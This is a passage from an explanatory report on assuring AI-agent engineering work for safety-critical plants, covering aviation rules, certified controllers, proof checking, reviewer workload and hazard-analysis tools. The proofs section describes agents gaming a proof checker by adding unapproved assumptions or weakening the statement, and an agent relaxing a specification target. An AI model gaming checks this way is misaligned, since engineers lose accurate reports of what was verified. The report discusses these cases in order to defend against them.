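Zietsman suggests applying the discipline to the model's written instructions, which do stay fixed. A prompt would state what counts as success, how somebody will verify it and when the prompt expires. For example, the hazards agent's prompt might expire whenever the plant installs a new type of valve. This would make the agent's task clearer and easier to audit, though it would not make the model follow the prompt.

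The standards leave a more practical route. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies their central principle to AI. Under this principle, a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

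The words "fully" and "independently" both matter. A test of 40 cases does not fully verify a program. A second agent that reads the same data sheet is not usefully independent, because of the common-cause errors described earlier. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) adds that giving an AI reviewer a fresh session may reduce its bias towards earlier conclusions, but does not provide organisational independence, which requires a reviewer outside the team that did the work.

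### EASA's proposals and ED-324

Aviation rules specific to AI are still being developed. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its general requirements cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act. They apply to systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to individual areas of aviation.

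In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. Zietsman gives December 2026, and Tan still described the standard as a draft in October. EUROCAE has scheduled supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

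ED-324 concerns equipment that contains machine learning. If agents design a conventional controller, the finished product contains no machine learning, so the standard does not directly address their work. EASA's principle about verified outputs fits that case better. A chemical plant could also adopt the principle today, although EASA has no authority there.

### Checking the product

Designers can let agents work in any way and check what they produce. A checker can decide whether a program meets a stated property without information about who wrote it, in what order, or after how much discussion. The designer then has to justify confidence in the checker instead of the agents, and a checker is usually much smaller than the agents and changes less often.

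Tan tried this on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. Tan divided the workflow into 17 units and decided beforehand how AI could be used in each. An AI-generated program for the spar's geometry had to pass 23 mechanical checks, and it passed them all on the first attempt. Established software still calculated the stresses, and people decided whether to release documents AI had drafted.

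The stress calculation gave the most instructive result. Stress-analysis software divides a part into small cells, and engineers repeat the calculation with smaller cells to see whether the answer settles. Some of the stresses were comfortably low, but the evidence that they had settled did not meet the standard Tan had set in advance, so the workflow referred them to an engineer instead of passing them. A person or agent who saw only the low figures might well have accepted them. This is a single case run by the framework's own author, so it illustrates the method but does not measure how many errors it prevents.

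### Controllers with a certificate

Checking is especially useful when a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called S2C that takes advantage of this. One agent turns a request such as "settle within three seconds and reject disturbances" into a numerical specification. Another sets up an optimisation problem, and an ordinary mathematical solver computes the controller. Other agents test the design, revise the specification if a test fails and write the final code.

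The method describes the plant by a linear model:

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *Ew*

Here *x* contains the plant's deviations from their targets, *u* the control inputs and *w* the disturbances. The matrices *A*, *B* and *E* describe how the plant reacts. The controller sets *u* = *Kx*, so the task is to find a suitable *K*. The solver looks for *K* together with a second, positive definite matrix *P* that satisfies

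(*A* + *BK*)*P* + *P*(*A* + *BK*)ᵀ + 2α*P* ≺ 0

The sign ≺ 0 means the matrix on the left is negative definite, which a short calculation can confirm. If such a *P* exists, every deviation eventually decays at least as fast as e^(−α*t*), so *P* certifies stability. S2C sets α to 3.9 divided by the desired settling time, because e^(−3.9) is about 0.02 and engineers commonly call a plant settled when 2 per cent of the deviation remains. A further condition certifies a limit on how strongly disturbances affect the plant.

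With one variable, anyone can check a controller by hand, whether a professor or a chatbot proposed it. Suppose a pressure deviation would grow by 10 per cent per second without control, and the operators want it to settle in ten seconds. Then *A* = 0.1, *B* = 1 and α = 0.39, and the condition reduces to 0.1 + *K* < −0.39. A controller with *K* = −0.5 passes, because 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

With GPT-5, S2C found certified controllers for all 14 benchmark plants within six rounds. A single run of the solver without the agents succeeded on 57 per cent, or 71 per cent with the settling condition included. Weaker language models lowered the success rate, but a failed design can be recognised by its missing certificate, so a weak model mainly causes delay. The plants were small, with two to four variables each, and 12 of the 14 were stable without any controller. The results are therefore better evidence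 that the division of labour works than that it scales to larger plants such as refineries.

The certificate also does not limit how far a deviation can grow before it shrinks, which can happen when several variables interact. Li and colleagues measure this overshoot in 50 simulated runs per design but do not enforce a limit on it. This matters a great deal for a pressure vessel, because a controller with a valid certificate could still let the pressure pass 12 bar on its way back to 9. A safety filter of the kind described earlier could stop that, or the designer could add the pressure limit to the optimisation problem.

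Another gap arises when the agent that revises the specification relaxes the original target for disturbances because the solver cannot meet it. The certificate then applies to the relaxed target. This is sensible in exploratory design, but in safety-related work, ordinary code should compare the certified figures with the original request and send any difference to a person.

### Models that trace back to requirements

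Most engineering documents have no such compact certificate, but software can still check how they fit together. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents RADIANT, a method that generates a series of models from requirements an engineer writes by hand. The models are a list of concepts, a modelling language for the system, a model in that language and a state machine that describes the system's behaviour. Agents draft, check and tidy each model, and another agent records which requirement led to which element.

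These links save engineers from having to search for everything a changed requirement affects. The software stores a fingerprint of each requirement and compares it with the current text. If somebody changes the vessel's closing time from one second to two, the fingerprints no longer match, and the software can list every element linked to that requirement. The list is only as complete as the links, and RADIANT does not yet carry manual edits of a generated model back to the requirements.

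A model checker tests the state machine for deadlock and for endless internal activity that produces no visible step. If it finds a fault, an agent tries to repair it, much as in TraceFix. Wei and colleagues applied the method to an underwater vehicle with a safety controller that slows it near obstacles and steers it away from collisions. The generated state machine passed both checks.

The proof does not cover numerical thresholds, because RADIANT replaces numerical conditions with true-or-false variables to keep the model small enough to check. A rule such as "the nearest static obstacle is more than 300 mm away" becomes "the way is clear", so the checker would give the same result if somebody had typed 30 instead of 300. On the pressure vessel, the checker could show that the shut-off never gets stuck between open and closed, but it would accept a setting of 11.0, 11.5 or 15 bar.

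Wei and colleagues also compared the team of agents with a single agent, running each ten times with each of three models. One step required a program that builds a valid system model. The team succeeded at this step in all ten runs with DeepSeek-V4, four with Qwen3-max and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The single agent never succeeded with any model. The team had checks and repeated repairs, whereas the single agent made one attempt at each stage, so the gain may come from the checking rather than the number of agents.

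Even the single agents' state machines scored at least 0.97 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's version. This is not very surprising, because the engineer had already listed every state and transition condition in the requirements. In a study with six participants, RADIANT cut development time by a factor of 10 to 15, but people still did the hard thinking about what the vehicle should do.

### Proofs about programs

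The strongest mechanical check on software is a proof that covers every possible input. In 2009, researchers completed one of the best-known examples, for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The work took about 20 person-years, which explains why few projects attempted anything similar. Language models can reduce this labor by drafting many of the proof steps that specialists used to write by hand.

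For the vessel, the code agent could write the controller program and a proof that whenever the pressure reading is at least the shut-off setting, the program commands the valve to close in the same cycle. A proof checker such as Lean, which verified the deadlock-freedom result for ZipperGen, checks each step against a small set of logical rules. It rejects the proof if any step is wrong, however persuasive the agent's explanation is. Earlier failed attempts do not weaken a proof that passes.

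The same separation works for automated solvers. Tan notes that some solvers accompany a verdict with a certificate that a separate program can check, and researchers have formally verified some of these checkers. The solver can then be large and fast, and can contain many undiscovered faults, as long as the small checker is sound. According to *ESBMC*, DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 also increasingly recognise formal verification as a way to comply.

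An agent told to produce a proof can pass the proof checker without proving what the engineer intended. It may add a convenient assumption, such as that the sensor never reads low, or weaken the statement until it is easy to prove. Proof checkers can list the assumptions a proof uses, and ordinary code can reject any that the engineer has not approved. The engineer should also write or approve the statement itself and keep it in a file the agent cannot edit. She then has to read only a few lines very carefully, because the proof checker verifies the thousands of lines of proof.

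### The right property

A checked program may still be the wrong program. Checking the statement about the valve command does not show whether 11.5 bar is a safe setting. Tan draws on a classic argument by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson that a specification fulfils a requirement only in combination with facts about the world. Here, the requirement is that the pressure never exceeds 12 bar, and the specification is that the program commands the valve to close at 11.5 bar. To show that the specification fulfils the requirement, one also needs to know the sensor's error, how fast the pressure rises and how long the valve takes to close.

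An agent can write those facts into the proof as well:

11.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × *c* ≤ 12, provided that *c* ≤ 1.5

This is a clear improvement because the 1.5-second limit on the closing time *c* is now explicit. The proof still cannot show that the valve on the vessel meets that limit.

Incomplete specifications are harder to spot than false ones because there is no wrong sentence to find. S2C's missing limit on overshoot is an example. Traceability helps find requirements that no test covers, but it cannot reveal requirements that nobody wrote.

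### Reviewers who fall behind

If agents produce changes faster than people can judge them, reviewers may fall behind or start to skim. Koch cites a 2026 synthesis that identifies review, testing and integration, rather than writing code, as the bottleneck in AI-assisted engineering. An engineer who can review three changes a day but receives ten will have 140 waiting after 20 working days.

Skimming is a well-documented risk with any kind of automation. Tan summarises research in which both experts and beginners relied too heavily on automated advice, and training alone did not fix this. In one experiment, explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. A fluent four-page justification from the hazards agent could therefore make the engineer a worse reviewer. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not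 enough.

Mechanical checks reduce her load by rejecting bad work before it reaches her. The orchestrator can also stop accepting new requests when more than a few await review, so that the agents don't outpace her. The plant could test whether she is still reading carefully by occasionally mixing in changes that contain known errors and are blocked from reaching the controller. If she catches all of 30 such errors, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 10 per cent on the share she misses, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

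Koch proposes a way to avoid reviewing the same work twice. Each approval applies to one exact version of the program, under one exact set of requirements, and lists the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, tool or piece of hardware. Software checks again just before installation that none of these changes has occurred. The approval is no longer valid if the code agent corrects even a comment after she has signed, but it is unaffected if somebody revises an unrelated manual.

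The scheme also limits what each kind of evidence can establish. A unit test cannot replace a person's authority, and a failed test stays visible even if another test of the same claim passes. If the software lacks a complete record of what a result depends on, more of the evidence has to be renewed. Koch proposes this as a design, and there is no evidence yet that it improves safety in production.

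### Hazard analysis and the missing row

No checker can confirm that a list of hazards is complete, because there is no master list to compare it with, but software can make part of the search systematic. In STPA, the method Doshi and colleagues used to derive rules for tools, analysts ask of every command whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

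Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that prevents a language model from skipping any of these questions. The model first proposes the losses to avoid, the hazards that could cause them and the structure of controllers and commands. Ordinary code then creates one slot for each combination of controller, command and question. The model must fill every slot with an unsafe action or a reason none applies. Every unsafe action gets another slot for a constraint to prevent it.

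The vessel's shut-off has two commands, "close the valve" and "reopen it", which give eight slots. "Close the valve, too late" leads directly to the peak of 12.1 bar. But suppose a technician can bypass the shut-off during maintenance and the model omits the technician. The tool then does not check what happens if somebody forgets to restore the shut-off, yet its report still shows every slot filled. Including the technician's two commands, "bypass" and "restore", would add eight more slots.

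The number of unsafe actions identified depended heavily on the model in tests on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. With the same tool and instructions, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer lists aren't necessarily better, since they may contain duplicates or trivial entries. But an engineer who saw only the shorter lists wouldn't know that another model could produce four times as many entries.

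Repeating the analysis would not have warned her either, because a model that lists few unsafe actions can do so on every run. When four of the models were run again with two other seeds, the number of unsafe actions they listed varied by at most 12 per cent in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system. Comparing different models reveals more, but the comparison has to allow for differences in wording. The first version of the tool compared labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models had given the same controller different names.

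When DeepSeek-V3 returned eight cut-off answers, the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable" and noted the failure in its log. A hurried reader of the report could take "not applicable" to mean that no hazard exists. Before anyone uses the tool on a real plant, the label should change to "not answered", which is accurate and would prompt somebody to ask again.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied the method to the tool itself, in an analysis they call meta-STPA. It treats the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. It identified hazards such as a model call that nobody logs, a silent change of model version and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. The team derived eight rules for running the tool and linked each to the code that enforces it. For example, the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email while errors remain, unless the engineer records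 a reason for overriding the block.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered all eight rules when they analysed a description of the tool. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini recovered three. The team scored the analyses by keyword search, which measured whether the right subjects came up, not whether the analysis was sound. An earlier experiment had seemed to show that more detailed instructions improved coverage, but the team reported that the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

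A separate set of 21 principles for writing the analysis, such as not inventing standards and using measurable constraints, had a clearer effect. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, the principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Specific rules evidently help a model write a better analysis, though none of the tests measured how many real hazards it missed.

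### Risks within the team of agents

The vessel has its hazards, and the group of agents that designs the change can also fail in its own ways. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, examines groups in which one organisation controls every agent. It starts from the observation that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

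They identify six failure modes. Agents can pass on and reinforce one another's errors, lose information in communication, fail together because they share a model, or agree too readily. Earlier sections describe examples of these four. Agents can also make wrong assumptions about one another. For example, the code agent may assume that the hazards agent has read the maintenance log when it has not. Finally, agents can have conflicting goals. If the plant rewards the tests agent for clearing its queue and the hazards agent for caution, each may do its own job well while the pair handles changes badly.

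For each failure mode, Reid and colleagues ask what a test would measure. If the four agents solve a hundred invented cases in a simulator, they may have succeeded because the cases were tidy. Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including simulations, records from real use, comparisons with a simpler system and deliberate attempts to make the agents fail. Exposure should grow in stages. On the vessel, the agents might first repeat old changes whose outcomes are known, then work alongside engineers who ignore their output, and only then prepare changes for signature.

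The report helps a plant decide what to look for, but it doesn't estimate how serious a failure would be or define which risks are acceptable, since both depend on the site. It focuses on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, and on interactions between agents rather than between agents and people. A plant would have to add the engineer to the analysis, including what happens when she has 140 changes waiting.

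### Who checks what on the vessel

The request to raise the shut-off setting produces several documents and one program. Only part of the checking for each is suited to a machine.

| Agent output | What software can check | What the engineer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Revised requirement | Units, permitted range, a link to at least one test | Whether a higher setting is the right answer to the false trips |
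| Closing time | Whether the data sheet and the log agree, and how old each is | Which figure to believe, or whether to have the valve timed |
| Peak pressure | The arithmetic, recalculated from the current figures | Whether the formula describes this vessel, with its new feed pump |
| Controller program | A proof that the valve command follows the reading, and that nothing else changed | Whether that is the right property, and which assumptions to allow |
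| Test report | A repeat of every test, including one with a slow valve | Whether the cases cover the conditions the vessel will meet |
| Hazard analysis | Every slot filled, every hazard linked to a constraint | What is missing, with help from operators and technicians |
| Approval record | Whether the signature matches the exact program and requirements | Whether to sign |

Judging by the table, different agents need different evidence. The code agent needs little trust, because a proof and an exact comparison with the old program can expose most of its possible errors. The hazards agent needs much more, since its most dangerous error would be an omission. A second analysis would be a good use of people's time if they do it before seeing the agent's list, because reading the list first is likely to make them think along the same lines.

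The engineer should first have the valve's closing time checked, because a technician can measure it in minutes and the result may be enough to decide. If the valve closes in two seconds, she should reject 11.5 bar whatever the proof and the test report show, and ask the agents to develop the proposal to start the pump slowly instead.
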